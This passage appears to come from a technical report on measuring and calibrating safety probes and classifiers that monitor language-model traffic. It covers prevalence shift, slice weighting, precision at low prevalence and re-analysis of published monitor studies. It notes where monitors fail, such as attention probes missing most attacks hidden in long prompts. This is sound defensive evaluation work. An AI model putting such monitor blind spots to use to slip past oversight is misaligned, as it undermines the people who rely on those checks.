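Adjusting for prevalence shifts every score by the same amount in log-odds. For a balanced training set, π is 0.5 and logit(π) is zero. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the prior odds are 1 to 999, so the adjusted odds are 9 to 999 and the probability is 0.9%. A score of 0.99 becomes 9%, and a case needs a score of 0.999 to be as likely positive as negative. A balanced test set of 1,000 cases can't establish whether scores that high are calibrated, because if they are, only one in 1,000 cases scored at 0.999 should be negative.

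The right value of π sometimes differs from the raw share of positives. If developers weight the training examples so that both classes count equally, π is 0.5 regardless of how many examples each class has.

Developers with a labelled sample from deployment can estimate the shift directly. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) chooses the shift so that the average corrected score equals the share of positives in the sample. This makes the average right even if other things besides prevalence have changed, but individual scores can still be wrong.

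They also show that a sensible correction can have harmful effects later. In their study of lung cancer patients, 22.8% had the event that doctors were watching for. Their system uses conformal prediction, which gives each patient a set of possible outcomes and guarantees that, for example, 90% of sets contain the true one. It releases a patient without human review if the set contains only "no event". After the correction, the system released more patients, including some who went on to have the event. The 90% guarantee does little to prevent this, because it can hold even if the sets contain the true outcome for only 56% of patients with the event. If fewer than 10% of patients had the event, the guarantee could hold even if the sets were wrong for all of them.

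### When the mix of slices changes too

The correction assumes that the distribution of scores stays the same among positive cases and among negative cases. A change in the mix of slices breaks this assumption even if the probe scores each kind of message as before.

Suppose half of the negatives in a balanced test set are hard negatives, and only these ever score around 0.9. In deployment, the prevalence is 0.1% and hard negatives make up 1% of all negatives, so negatives score around 0.9 only a fiftieth as often as in the test set. The ratio f₁/f₀ at that score rises from 9 to 450, and the true probability is 31%, whereas correcting for prevalence alone gives 0.9%. If hard negatives are instead common in traffic but missing from the test set, the corrected scores are too high, and reviewers will find fewer real cases than they expect.

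A weighted calibration curve can take both changes into account. Each test case gets an importance weight w, the frequency of its kind in deployment divided by its frequency in the test set. The two coordinates of each point become

weighted mean score = Σ w_i s_i / Σ w_i

weighted observed share = Σ w_i y_i / Σ w_i,

with sums over the cases in the bin. In the weighted ECE, each bin counts in proportion to its total weight instead of its number of cases.

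In the example, the weight is 0.002 for positives, about 0.04 for hard negatives and about 3.96 for everyday negatives. A bin with 90 positives and 10 hard negatives has a weighted share of 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.40), or 31%. If the weights corrected only for prevalence, every negative would have a weight of 1.998, and the same bin would give the misleading 0.9%. The 31% estimate is also fragile because it depends on only ten negatives. With five, it would be 47%. Confidence intervals for a weighted curve therefore have to reflect the raw counts.

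### A calibrated probe with two miscalibrated slices

Suppose the invented probe also runs on 1,000 tool-use logs, and its scores there have the same distribution as on the chat messages.

| Mean score | Positive, chat | Positive, tool-use logs | Positive, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 12 of 600 (2%) | 48 of 600 (8%) | 5% |
| 0.30 | 30 of 150 (20%) | 60 of 150 (40%) | 30% |
| 0.50 | 35 of 100 (35%) | 65 of 100 (65%) | 50% |
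| 0.70 | 55 of 100 (55%) | 85 of 100 (85%) | 70% |
| 0.90 | 40 of 50 (80%) | 50 of 50 (100%) | 90% |
| ECE | 0.068 | 0.068 | 0 |

The pooled curve lies exactly on the diagonal, but the probe is overconfident on chat messages and underconfident on tool-use logs. These errors cancel only when the two slices are equally common. If 90% of real traffic were chat, 58% of the cases scored at 0.7 would be positive instead of 70%.

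If the system knows which slice a case belongs to, it can use a separate correction for each slice. This keeps the order of cases within a slice but can change the order between slices. A tool-use log with a score of 0.5 now gets 65% and moves ahead of a chat message with a score of 0.7, which gets 55%. The pooled Brier score improves from 0.111 to 0.103, even though the pooled ECE was already zero.

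A probe is multicalibrated if, for every slice on a declared list, the observed share of positives is close to the score at each score level. Correcting each slice separately can cause conflicts when slices overlap. For example, the corrections for Spanish and for long conversations may give different scores to a long conversation in Spanish. Some multicalibration algorithms adjust the scores in many small steps and have theoretical guarantees. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) cites experiments in which Platt and temperature scaling were competitive with these algorithms.

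Results can improve on average while getting worse on the worst slice. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) recalibrates a language model's judgments of whether a response is unsafe, using yes/no questions about the model's written reasoning. The version with the most questions had the best Brier score and about the same average calibration error across topics, but the error on the worst topic increased. A report should therefore give the worst slice's calibration error as well as the mean.

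### A probe moved to new videos

The most detailed evidence on how changes in prevalence affect a probe's calibration comes from video-language models. In *Have I Seen Enough?*, Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026) trained probes to detect whether a model had already been shown the footage it needed to answer a question. They call such moments "ready". They trained one probe on a dataset in which 68.8% of the video windows were ready, then applied it unchanged to OVO-Bench, a benchmark with its own labels, where 13.1% were ready.

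The probe still ranked the windows fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.748, compared with 0.832 for a probe trained on OVO-Bench itself. But its average score on the new videos was 0.94, and it classified 99.3% of the windows as ready. Its accuracy at the old threshold was 13.8%, and its ECE was 0.808.

In twelve evaluation cells, Ben-Ami and colleagues then kept the probe fixed and chose a new threshold with labels from eight videos, repeating this 200 times with different videos. In seven of the cells, between 13% and 29% of cases were ready, although the probe's scores had been standardised on balanced data. Accuracy at the old threshold in these cells was on average 0.233 below accuracy at the best possible threshold, and the new threshold closed 92.7% of this gap. In the other five cells, which were balanced, the average gap was only 0.008 and the new threshold made accuracy worse. A developer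 therefore has to know whether the prevalence has changed before deciding whether to adjust the threshold.

The table gives accuracies for four of the seven cells. The two new thresholds use the same eight videos. One comes from Platt scaling with only b adjusted, and the other maximises TPR minus FPR.

| Test set | Ready | Old threshold | New, Platt | New, TPR − FPR | Best possible | Always "not ready" |
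|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OVO-Bench | 13.1% | 13.8% | 86.5% | 69.6% | 86.8% | 86.9% |
| Fine-grained Action | 27.3% | 57.6% | 72.8% | 64.6% | 73.1% | 72.7% |
| NExT-GQA | 19.7% | 67.4% | 80.1% | 65.2% | 80.6% | 80.3% |
| ActivityNet | 18.5% | 47.2% | 81.0% | 59.8% | 81.5% | 81.5% |

The last column shows that the 92.7% is weak evidence of usefulness. On three of the four test sets, the repaired probe is slightly less accurate than a rule that always answers "not ready". Even with the best possible threshold, the probe beats that rule by at most 0.028 in the seven cells. The eight videos usefully stop the probe from calling almost everything ready, but accuracy at one threshold can't measure what the probe's ranking contributes. Ben-Ami and colleagues also make this point, and they judge the probe by how well it picks the moment to answer.

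A change in prevalence can't fully explain the result on OVO-Bench, although the paper attributes the gain entirely to it. If ready and not-ready windows had kept their score distributions, the fall in prevalence from 68.8% to 13.1% would have lowered the average score. The probe is a logistic regression, so its average score on its training data is roughly the training prevalence, but on OVO-Bench the average rose to 0.94. Even if every ready window scored 1.0, the not-ready windows must have averaged at least 0.93. The prevalence correction would lower the overall average only to about 0.51, still far above 13.1%. Eight labelled videos help partly because they also reveal the change in score distributions, which no estimate of prevalence could do.

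### Safety classifiers at lower prevalence

Weng and colleagues examined prevalence more directly by reweighting their two safety benchmarks. Unsafe inputs originally made up 38.1% and 43.0% of the benchmarks, and the team recalculated its results for shares of 25%, 10% and 5%. They compared the score of the single wording with the lowest training loss to the average score over 15 wordings of the same question. Seven models and two benchmarks gave 14 comparisons.

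At the original prevalence, averaging gave a significantly lower cross-entropy loss than the single wording in 13 of the 14 comparisons and a significantly lower ECE in 12. At 5% prevalence, averaging had the lower loss in 12 comparisons and the lower ECE in 10, and the single wording had the lower ECE in the other four. For Llama-3.2-11B on one benchmark, averaging reduced the ECE by 0.200 at the original prevalence but increased it by 0.066 at 5%. A likely reason is that averaging pulls scores towards the middle, which leaves many harmless inputs with scores far above 5%.

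The choice between two methods can therefore depend on the prevalence used to compare them. The test didn't include the log-odds correction, so it shows what happens when a team doesn't adjust its scores as positives become rarer. Reweighting also keeps the distribution of scores within each class fixed, but real changes in the data often alter it.

The study's move from one benchmark to the other is an example. The share of unsafe inputs was 40.3% in the training data and 43.0% on the second benchmark, so the prevalence correction would shift the log-odds by only 0.11. Yet the average ECE of the calibrated single wordings rose from 0.042 on test data from the first benchmark, where calibration had improved the probabilities, to 0.133 on the second. A threshold set for a 5% FPR on the training data gave an FPR of 19.5% on the second benchmark. The averaged scores, also calibrated, had an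 ECE of 0.097 and an FPR of 17.4% there.

### Calibration evidence for language-model probes

A brief literature search turned up no published calibration curve for a safety probe in a language model. One could easily exist in an appendix, but papers do not routinely report such curves.

The closest results come from probes that detect whether medical statements are correct. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) measured calibration in 16 combinations of language model and register (style of language). The probes were good at ranking correct statements above incorrect ones, but their average ECE was 0.341. Platt scaling reduced it to 0.135 and isotonic regression to 0.234. After Platt scaling, 15 of the 16 combinations still had an ECE above 0.05, the usual limit for calling a classifier well calibrated. For one model,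 the threshold that maximised TPR minus FPR ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the register, so no single threshold would have suited every register.

For safety probes, the evidence concerns thresholds, which often failed on new data in Gao and Schwarz's tests. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests in four model families. A probe trained on a base model kept a similar AUROC on later versions of that model, but a threshold set on one dataset also failed on another. On an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. The paper recommends that anyone deploying such a probe recalibrate it and measure its FPR on their own data.

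## Weighting test results by how often each case occurs in use

Labeling a sample of real traffic is the most direct way to learn how often a probe errs in use, but labels are expensive and attacks are rare. If developers know how common each kind of case is, they can instead weight the cases in an ordinary test set so that the mix matches the deployment distribution.

### The weighted estimate

Let t_k be the share of test cases in slice k, d_k the share of deployed cases in that slice, and r_k the probe's error rate on it. The pooled score on the test set is Σ t_k × r_k, but the developer wants Σ d_k × r_k. An importance weight of w_k = d_k / t_k for every case in slice k turns one into the other:

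Σ t_k × w_k × r_k = Σ t_k × (d_k / t_k) × r_k = Σ d_k × r_k.

To weight a table of slice results, the developer multiplies each slice's rate by that slice's share of deployment and adds up the products. In the invented test set from earlier, the FPR is 10% on Spanish messages and 3.75% on the others. If Spanish makes up 2% of harmless traffic, the weighted FPR is 0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 3.75%, or 3.9%.

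The TPR is weighted by each slice's share of positive cases, whereas the FPR is weighted by its share of harmless traffic, because the FPR is measured only on harmless messages. The probe's TPR is 60% in Spanish and 85% in other languages. If 2% of attacks are in Spanish, the weighted TPR is 84.5%. If attackers have noticed the weakness and write half of their requests in Spanish, it is 72.5%. Using overall traffic shares for both rates is an easy mistake to make, but they are little guide to the mix of attacks because almost all traffic is harmless.

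The weighted estimate is right only if two conditions hold. First, every kind of case that occurs in use must appear in the test. If untested kinds make up 3% of harmless traffic and the FPR on the rest is 1%, the overall FPR could be anywhere from 0.97% to 3.97%. Second, within each slice, the probe must perform the same in use as in the test. This may not hold if, for example, the Spanish test messages are machine translations and the real ones come from native speakers. Finer slices make the second condition more plausible, but they leave more slices with few or no test cases.

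A macro-average ignores deployment shares. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) uses a bridge to explain how such an average can mislead. The bridge alternates between safe spans of 2 metres and dangerous spans of 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a walker covers 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance walked is 6.8 metres. In the paper's economic model, gaps in an AI system's knowledge vary randomly in length, and the gap around a random task is on average twice as long as the average gap. This result depends on the assumption that users' tasks fall evenly across the space. If developers train most heavily on common requests, users may meet fewer errors than the macro-average suggests.

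### Weights without slices

Sometimes nobody has recorded the attributes that define the slices. A developer can then estimate the weights from activations, which are available for both the test cases and the traffic. One method trains a classifier to tell the two apart and gives each test case the weight

w = P / (1 − P),

where P is the estimated probability that the case came from traffic. Test cases that resemble real traffic get large weights, and the method needs no labels for the traffic.

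Naranjo-Alcazar, Mesaros and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems*, tested weighting on a network that recognises places from sound. They had labels for all 1,620 recordings, so they knew the true accuracy. They then selected subsets of the recordings in several biased ways and checked whether weighting recovered that accuracy using only the subsets' labels.

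The results depended on how they chose the recordings. When they picked recordings as different as possible from those already chosen, the unweighted accuracy was too low, and the weights brought it close to the true accuracy with up to 300 labels. When they picked the most central recording of each cluster, the same weights overshot, and two other methods of estimating weights did better. No method helped when they picked the recordings on which the network was least certain. The first condition probably failed there, because no weights can make up for confidently classified recordings that aren't in the sample.

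A developer with a biased test set needs a random labelled sample to tell which of these situations applies. Weighting is harder for probes, because their inputs are activations with thousands of dimensions and many test sets consist of templates. A classifier may separate such a test set from traffic perfectly, which makes P close to zero for every test case and the weights useless. A developer should report this result, because it shows how little the test set resembles real use.

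### What weighting costs in data

Unequal weights make an estimate less precise, because a few heavily weighted cases can dominate it. The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw².

Suppose one slice accounts for 99% of traffic and another for 1%, and the developer can afford 1,000 test cases.

| Common cases | Rare cases | Weight, common | Weight, rare | Effective sample size |
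|---|---|---|---|---|
| 990 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 500 | 500 | 1.98 | 0.02 | 510 |
| 10 | 990 | 99 | 0.01 | 10 |

The even split is often a good choice because it provides 500 cases from the rare slice instead of ten, though it roughly halves the effective sample for the overall rate. The last row shows the risk of reweighting a test set that consists almost entirely of unusual cases.

The formula assumes that individual results vary about equally in every slice. When the slice rates differ, the variance of the weighted rate is Σ d_k² × r_k × (1 − r_k) / n_k, where n_k is the number of test cases in slice k. Kramár and colleagues use this kind of formula to calculate margins of error for their language-model classifiers.

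### Precision at realistic prevalence

Prevalence is the frequency that affects a monitor's usefulness most. With π for prevalence,

precision = π × TPR / [π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR].

The table applies this to a probe with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, on a million messages.

| Prevalence | Positives caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450,000 | 5,000 | 98.9% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% |
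| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

Every row describes the same probe, yet almost every alarm is right on a balanced test set and more than 99 in 100 are wrong at a prevalence of 0.01%. For half of the alarms to be right at that prevalence with the same TPR, the probe would need an FPR of about 0.009%. To show with 95% confidence that the FPR is this low, the developer would have to test about 33,300 harmless cases and get no false alarms.

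Precision should be calculated from the weighted TPR and FPR, because averaging slice precisions by traffic share gives the wrong answer. Precision is also a poor guide to the miss rate. In the Spanish example, at a prevalence of 0.1%, increasing the share of attacks in Spanish from 2% to 50% raises the miss rate from 15.5% to 27.5%, but precision falls only from 2.1% to 1.8%, which hardly anyone would notice in a queue of alarms.

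### Where the frequencies come from

Public chat logs such as *WildChat* are the easiest usage data to get. But *WildChat* users received free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their conversations, so they may use a chatbot differently from paying customers or companies.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, provide a rare check on how well such a log represents real traffic. They tested two Anthropic systems that block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They set each system's thresholds so that it would refuse 0.1% of *WildChat*, but on production traffic the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%. The refusal rate on the public log was therefore 1.4 times the production rate for one system and 2.6 times for the other. These errors are small for many purposes, but because the ratios differ,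 a developer couldn't apply a single correction to every classifier.

In 2025 and 2026, laboratories including OpenAI and Anthropic published studies of how people use their chatbots. These studies reflect a laboratory's own deployment distribution more closely than public logs do. But they mostly sort conversations by topic or kind of work, so they are more useful for weighting topic slices than for estimating how many attacks come in very long prompts. Each study also covers one company's products over a particular period, and the mix of uses can change quickly when the company launches a new agent.

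Developers can also run classifiers on their own traffic. This works well for length, which a program can count exactly, and fairly well for widely spoken languages. It works badly for rare harms. If 0.01% of messages are harmful, a detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% flags 1.009% of traffic, about a hundred times the true prevalence. A standard correction from epidemiology is

π = (flagged share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR),

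which recovers 0.01% if both rates are exactly right. If the developer believes that the FPR is 0.9% instead of 1%, the formula gives 0.12%, which is twelve times too high. For rare harms, human reviewers have to check the flagged messages.

### Failure rates multiplied by prevalence

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, apply frequency weights to results that researchers have already published. They reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or solely on pass/fail rates. Their proposal is to multiply a model's failure rate in each category of harm by the category's share of real queries:

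calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence.

The refusal rates come from the AIR 2024 benchmark and the prevalences from *WildChat*. The table shows results for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model.

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of queries | Harmful queries answered, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
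| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |

These figures follow the paper's appendix. A table in the main text gives each of the last two categories the other's refusal rate and results, which makes violence look like the larger source of exposure.

The refusal rates for violence and sexual content differ by four percentage points, but the exposures differ almost tenfold. If the categories don't overlap, sexual content accounts for 90% of the harmful answers. Weighting the four categories by prevalence instead of equally raises the average failure rate from 10.4% to 18.5%.

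Yu and colleagues write that their method preserves the ranking of models, which is true within a category, but the ranking can change when the categories are added up. Claude 3 Opus refuses an average of 85.1% of harmful queries across the four categories, and the small Llama 3 model refuses 82.9%. When the categories are weighted by their prevalence in *WildChat*, however, the harmful queries that Opus answers make up 2.0% of all traffic, compared with 1.4% for Llama, because Llama refuses more of the sexual requests, which are common.

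This reversal is calculated from the published rates, and it is reliable only to the extent that the two sources cover similar content. The benchmark's prompts ask for content that company policies or regulations forbid, while sexual content in *WildChat* may include much milder fiction, so the benchmark's refusal rate may not apply to *WildChat*. A prevalence as low as the 0.05% for self-harm is also hard to measure. A detector with an FPR of 0.1% would flag twice that share of traffic that contained no self-harm. Yu and colleagues acknowledge the sampling bias in *WildChat* and present the method as a way to compare orders of magnitude.

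Yu and colleagues also test chatbots on scenarios about adolescents' mental health, weighting the results partly by how many people use each product. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses in 12.5% of the scenarios about suicide attempts with injury. Yet the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times higher for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because they put its platform's share of use at 59% and Claude's at 3%. That estimate would help a health agency decide where to intervene, but a parent choosing between the two chatbots would want the failure rates without the market shares.

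### Counting alarms on live traffic

A developer who runs the monitor on real traffic can measure false alarms without weighting the results. Cunningham and colleagues did this for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, using a shadow deployment, in which the monitor scores real queries but doesn't act on the results. A linear probe monitored every exchange and escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The combined system flagged 0.05% of queries.

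These are shares of all traffic and not strict FPRs, since

flagged share = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR.

When harmful queries are rare, the share of queries flagged is effectively an upper limit on the false positive rate, so the full system's false positive rate was at most about 0.05%. Reviewers would have to read the flagged queries and count the harmful ones to find out how far below that limit it was.

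Live traffic includes every kind of harmless query in its true proportion, but the average can still hide a slice with a high FPR. Cunningham and colleagues note that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, but they don't give the rate for those requests on live traffic. Suppose that harmless biology questions make up 0.5% of queries and receive all the false flags. The FPR for those questions would then be 10%, while the overall FPR stayed at 0.05%.

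The paper compares its 0.05% refusal rate with 0.38% for the previous generation, but most of this apparent improvement can't be credited to the final design. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) obtained the older figure from 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, so it represents only about 19 additional refusals, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.24% to 0.59%. It is also a share of conversations, whereas the new figure is a share of queries, and a conversation can contain many queries. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older design, it refused 0.073% of production traffic. Two intermediate designs refused 0.038% and 0.036%, less than the final one.

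Misses are hard to measure because nobody sees them. Suppose that 0.01% of queries are harmful and the system catches 90% of them. A million queries then include ten misses among about 999,500 unflagged queries. Reviewers would have to read 100,000 random unflagged queries to find one miss on average, and about 300,000 to have a 95% chance of finding any. Reading only the highest-scoring unflagged queries would find misses that scored just below the threshold but overlook the worst failures, such as attacks diluted in very long prompts. The larger classifier can't be used to find the probe's misses either, because it only receives what the probe escalates.

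The TPR must therefore come from a test set of attacks, and weighting it requires knowing what share of attacks in use are of each kind. If developers estimate those shares from the attacks they catch, they will underestimate the kinds that their probe misses. Suppose 10% of attacks are hidden in long prompts and the rest are short. The attention probe in the Gemini study catches 12% of long attacks and 90% of short ones, so long attacks would make up only 1.5% of the attacks it caught. A developer who used that share as a weight would estimate a miss rate of 11.1%, when the true rate is 17.8%.

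### Frequency and cost in the Gemini test error

The weights so far describe how often cases occur. A monitor's designers also have to decide how bad each error is. The expected cost per request combines the two:

expected cost = Σ d_k × r_k × c_k,

where d_k is now the slice's share of all requests, harmless and harmful, and c_k is the cost of an error in slice k. Frequencies are facts that better data could settle. Costs are judgments, and two teams with the same traffic can reasonably disagree about them.

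The Gemini study's weights of 50 for everyday requests, 5 for attacks and 2 for hard negatives combine how often each case occurs with how bad an error on it is. Kramár and colleagues justify them partly by how rare attacks are and partly by their wish to almost never flag an everyday request. How bad the weights imply a missed attack is therefore depends on how common attacks are. The ratio of 50 to 5 implies that a missed attack is about ten times as bad as a false alarm on an everyday request if one request in 100 is an attack, and about 1,000 times as bad if one in 10,000 is.

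The published test errors also don't follow from the stated formula, which gives each attack slice a weight of 5. Recalculating the errors from the nine slice rates reproduces the published column, to within 0.04 percentage points for all 16 classifiers, with a weight of 2 for each attack slice. For Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a prompted classifier, the two everyday rates add up to 1.0%, the two hard-negative rates to 33.76% and the five miss rates to 57.54%, which gives

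(50 × 1.0 + 2 × 33.76 + 2 × 57.54) / 114 = 2.04%.

The divisor is the sum of the nine weights. With a weight of 5 for each attack slice, it is 129 and the error is 3.14%. The table repeats the calculation for the six classifiers with the lowest published errors and for the two linear probes compared at the start. The study does not report the values in the last two columns, which are calculated from its rounded rates.

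| Classifier | Published error | Attack slices weighted 2 | Attack slices weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 2.04% | 2.04% | 3.14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 2.21% | 2.19% | 4.14% |
| Attention probe, trained partly on long prompts | 2.38% | 2.37% | 3.93% |
| Windowed attention probe, maximum taken in testing | 2.50% | 2.48% | 3.55% |
| Probe found by automated search | 2.53% | 2.51% | 4.20% |
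| Windowed attention probe, selected by the team | 2.64% | 2.62% | 4.24% |
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 6.18% | 6.18% | 12.31% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 8.63% | 8.63% | 8.45% |

If every attack slice gets the stated weight, Gemini 2.5 Pro falls from second place to fourth, behind two probes. The linear probes also swap places, so the mean probe's lead over the running-average probe depends on how one reads the formula.

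The likely explanation is that the formula leaves out a step. If the team first averaged the slices within each group (two everyday, two hard-negative and five attack) and then weighted the three averages by 50, 2 and 5, each slice's weight would be 25, 1 or 1 respectively, the same ratio as 50, 2 and 2. Including this step also reproduces the errors the study reports for another set of weights. It doesn't affect the choice of thresholds, because the validation data contain only one everyday slice and one attack slice.

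Neither version separates the leading classifiers reliably. The study's variance formula gives a margin of error of about ±0.35 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Where the paper doesn't give sample sizes, this calculation uses sizes inferred from the published rates. The 812 long everyday prompts account for more than half of the variance, while the 33,132 short ones account for less than 1%.

With the weights from the study's appendix, where a missed attack counts as 1, an attention probe that misses 92.2% of long attacks has an error of 0.94% and ties with Gemini 2.5 Pro for third place. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which misses 6.1% of long attacks, ranks eighth, with an error of 1.32%. Kramár and colleagues abandoned these weights because they led to very high miss rates, but published the results for transparency.

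### The Gemini slices with traffic shares

None of these errors is weighted by measured frequencies, and each counts short and long everyday requests equally. Suppose instead that harmless traffic is 98.9% short everyday requests, 0.1% long everyday requests, 0.9% short hard negatives and 0.1% multi-turn hard negatives, and that 80% of attacks are short, 10% are multi-turn, 8% use known jailbreaks, 1% are long and 1% come from automated red teaming. These shares are invented, but the rates for each slice are the published ones.

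| | Mean, linear | Attention | Maximum, 20 heads | Windowed attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published test error | 6.18% | 3.53% | 38.14% | 2.64% |
| Weighted FPR | 1.15% | 0.39% | 1.25% | 0.77% |
| Weighted miss rate | 24.4% | 13.1% | 10.7% | 10.1% |
| Precision at 0.1% prevalence | 6.2% | 18.2% | 6.7% | 10.5% |
| Miss rate on the worst slice | 99.1% | 87.9% | 38.5% | 42.5% |

Weighting changes the maximum-based probe's results most. About 36 of the 38 points in its published error come from false alarms on long everyday requests. These requests are so rare in traffic that their false alarms add only 0.08 points to the weighted FPR, and the probe has about the same FPR as the mean probe but misses far fewer attacks. For a coding assistant where a tenth of the harmless requests include whole codebases, these false alarms would add 8.2 points and make the probe unusable at this threshold.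 The published error is correct for a product in which half of everyday requests are extremely long.

### Rare and severe cases

The strongest argument against frequency weights is that they can hide serious failures on rare cases, as the same table shows. The attention probe has the lowest FPR, the highest precision, and a weighted miss rate only three percentage points above the best, yet it misses 87.9% of long attacks. Because long attacks are 1% of the assumed mix, they add less than one percentage point to its weighted miss rate. If they also come from the most capable attackers, the weighted miss rate barely reflects the failure that matters most. The weights will also be wrong if attackers switch to long prompts.

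Cost weights can in principle correct for severity, but severity often varies so much that a typical value is misleading. For example, Yu and colleagues estimate what copyright infringement by a chatbot might cost a medium-sized platform. They multiply a failure rate of 0.6%, a jailbreak prevalence of 1%, a litigation rate of 0.2%, 3.65 million queries a year and a typical award of $31,591. The product is about $14,000 a year, or roughly $10,000 in their rounding to powers of ten. An award of $2.9 million, from the high end of the distribution, raises it to about $1.3 million. The expected cost depends on the mean award rather than the typical one. If the awards follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the mean is about 13 times the typical award, because a few very large awards dominate it.

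A pooled score still weights each slice by the number of cases the researchers happened to collect, so dropping the usage weights doesn't solve the problem. A report should print the weighted FPR and TPR, and the share of use assumed for each slice, beside the unweighted slice results. For attacks, where the shares are mostly guesses, it should give the result for a range of shares and for the worst slice. The weighted rate is linear in the shares, so its highest and lowest values are at the extremes of the range, and a few rows are usually enough.

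A range also shows when a decision depends on the weights. At a prevalence of 0.1% and with the invented shares, the windowed probe is a better choice than the attention probe if a missed attack is at least 127 times as bad as a false alarm. If long attacks make up 20% of attacks instead of 1%, and the other kinds shrink in proportion, the threshold falls to about 20. A team that considers a miss 1,000 times as bad should choose the windowed probe in both cases, so it doesn't need better data on attack frequencies. If the team considers a miss only 50 times as bad, the choice depends on how common long attacks are, and the team should find out more about that before relying on either weighted score.

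## What a reader can infer when slices, weights or calibration are missing

Many published results lack a breakdown by slice, traffic shares or a calibration curve. A reader can usually still work out upper and lower limits on the probe's performance with a little arithmetic, but these limits are often wide. For example, a probe with a pooled error rate of 2% could get every case wrong in a slice that makes up 2% of the test set.

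### From a pooled rate to a slice

Suppose the pooled error rate is e. One slice, with a share s of the cases, has an error rate r, and the remaining cases have an error rate r′. Then

e = s × r + (1 − s) × r′.

If a slice makes up a share s of cases and the pooled error rate is e, the slice's error rate r is at most e / s, because the error rate on the remaining cases, r′, can't be below zero. A pooled error rate of 2% allows an error rate of 20% in a slice with a tenth of the cases, or 100% in a slice with a fiftieth. Since r′ can't be above 1, r is also at least (e − (1 − s)) / s, but this bound is useful only for large slices. For example, if the pooled miss rate is 10% and short messages make up 95% of attacks, the miss rate on short messages must be between 5.3% and 10.5%. The miss rate on the other 5% of attacks could be anything from zero to 100%.

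For an FPR, s is the slice's share of harmless cases. For a miss rate, it is the slice's share of positive cases. Sampling error widens the limits. If the 2% comes from 20 errors in 1,000 cases, its 95% interval extends to 3.1%, and the limit for a slice with a tenth of the cases rises from 20% to 31%.

### From the test set to deployment

When a report gives slice results but no traffic shares, the deployed rate is a weighted average of the slice rates with unknown weights, so it must lie between the best and worst slice rates. The windowed attention probe in the Gemini study has FPRs from 0.7% to 11.5% on its four harmless slices, so its FPR in use could be anywhere in that range. Knowing even roughly what the traffic contains can narrow the range a lot. If at least 90% of harmless traffic consists of short everyday requests, where the FPR is 0.7%, the overall FPR can't exceed 0.9 × 0.7%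 + 0.1 × 11.5%, or about 1.8%.

When the slice results are missing too, a reader can still put an upper limit on the deployed error by assuming how far the test mix differs from real use. Weighting multiplies each slice's contribution to the pooled error e by its importance weight, so if no weight is larger than W, the deployed error is at most W × e. For example, if no kind of case is more than five times as common in use as in the test, a pooled error of 2% implies a deployed error of at most 10%. These limits hold only for kinds of cases that the test contains, and only if the probe has the same error rate on each kind in use.

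Without the prevalence, precision is undetermined. At a fixed TPR and a fixed FPR above zero, it can take any value from 0 to 100% as positives go from very rare to universal. The two rates do tell the reader how common positives must be for half of the alarms to be right:

π = FPR / (FPR + TPR).

For a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, this is 1.1%. Below that prevalence, most alarms are false.

A published flag rate on live traffic also puts an upper limit on precision. Correctly flagged cases can't outnumber harmful ones, so precision is at most the prevalence of harmful cases divided by the flag rate. In the shadow deployment of Cunningham and colleagues, the first-stage probe flagged about 5.5% of traffic and the full system flagged 0.05%. If 0.01% of queries were harmful, precision would be at most 0.18% for the probe and 20% for the full system. The probe's low precision is tolerable because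 it only escalates exchanges to the next stage. A reader who mistook its 5.5% for a refusal rate would overstate refusals by a factor of 110.

### What an AUROC guarantees at one threshold

Many papers report an AUROC and no operating point. To see what this implies, plot the TPR against the FPR for every threshold. The AUROC is the area under this curve, which never falls. Let t be the TPR where the FPR is α. To the left of α the curve is no higher than t, and to the right it is no higher than 1. The area is therefore at most α × t + (1 − α), which rearranges to

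t ≥ 1 − (1 − AUROC) / α.

An AUROC of 0.99 guarantees a TPR of at least 90% at a 10% FPR, 80% at 5% and 50% at 2%, but guarantees nothing at 1%. If 1% of harmless messages score above all the harmful ones and the other 99% score below them, the AUROC is exactly 0.99, but any threshold with an FPR below 1% catches no harmful messages. A small slice of hard negatives could produce this pattern.

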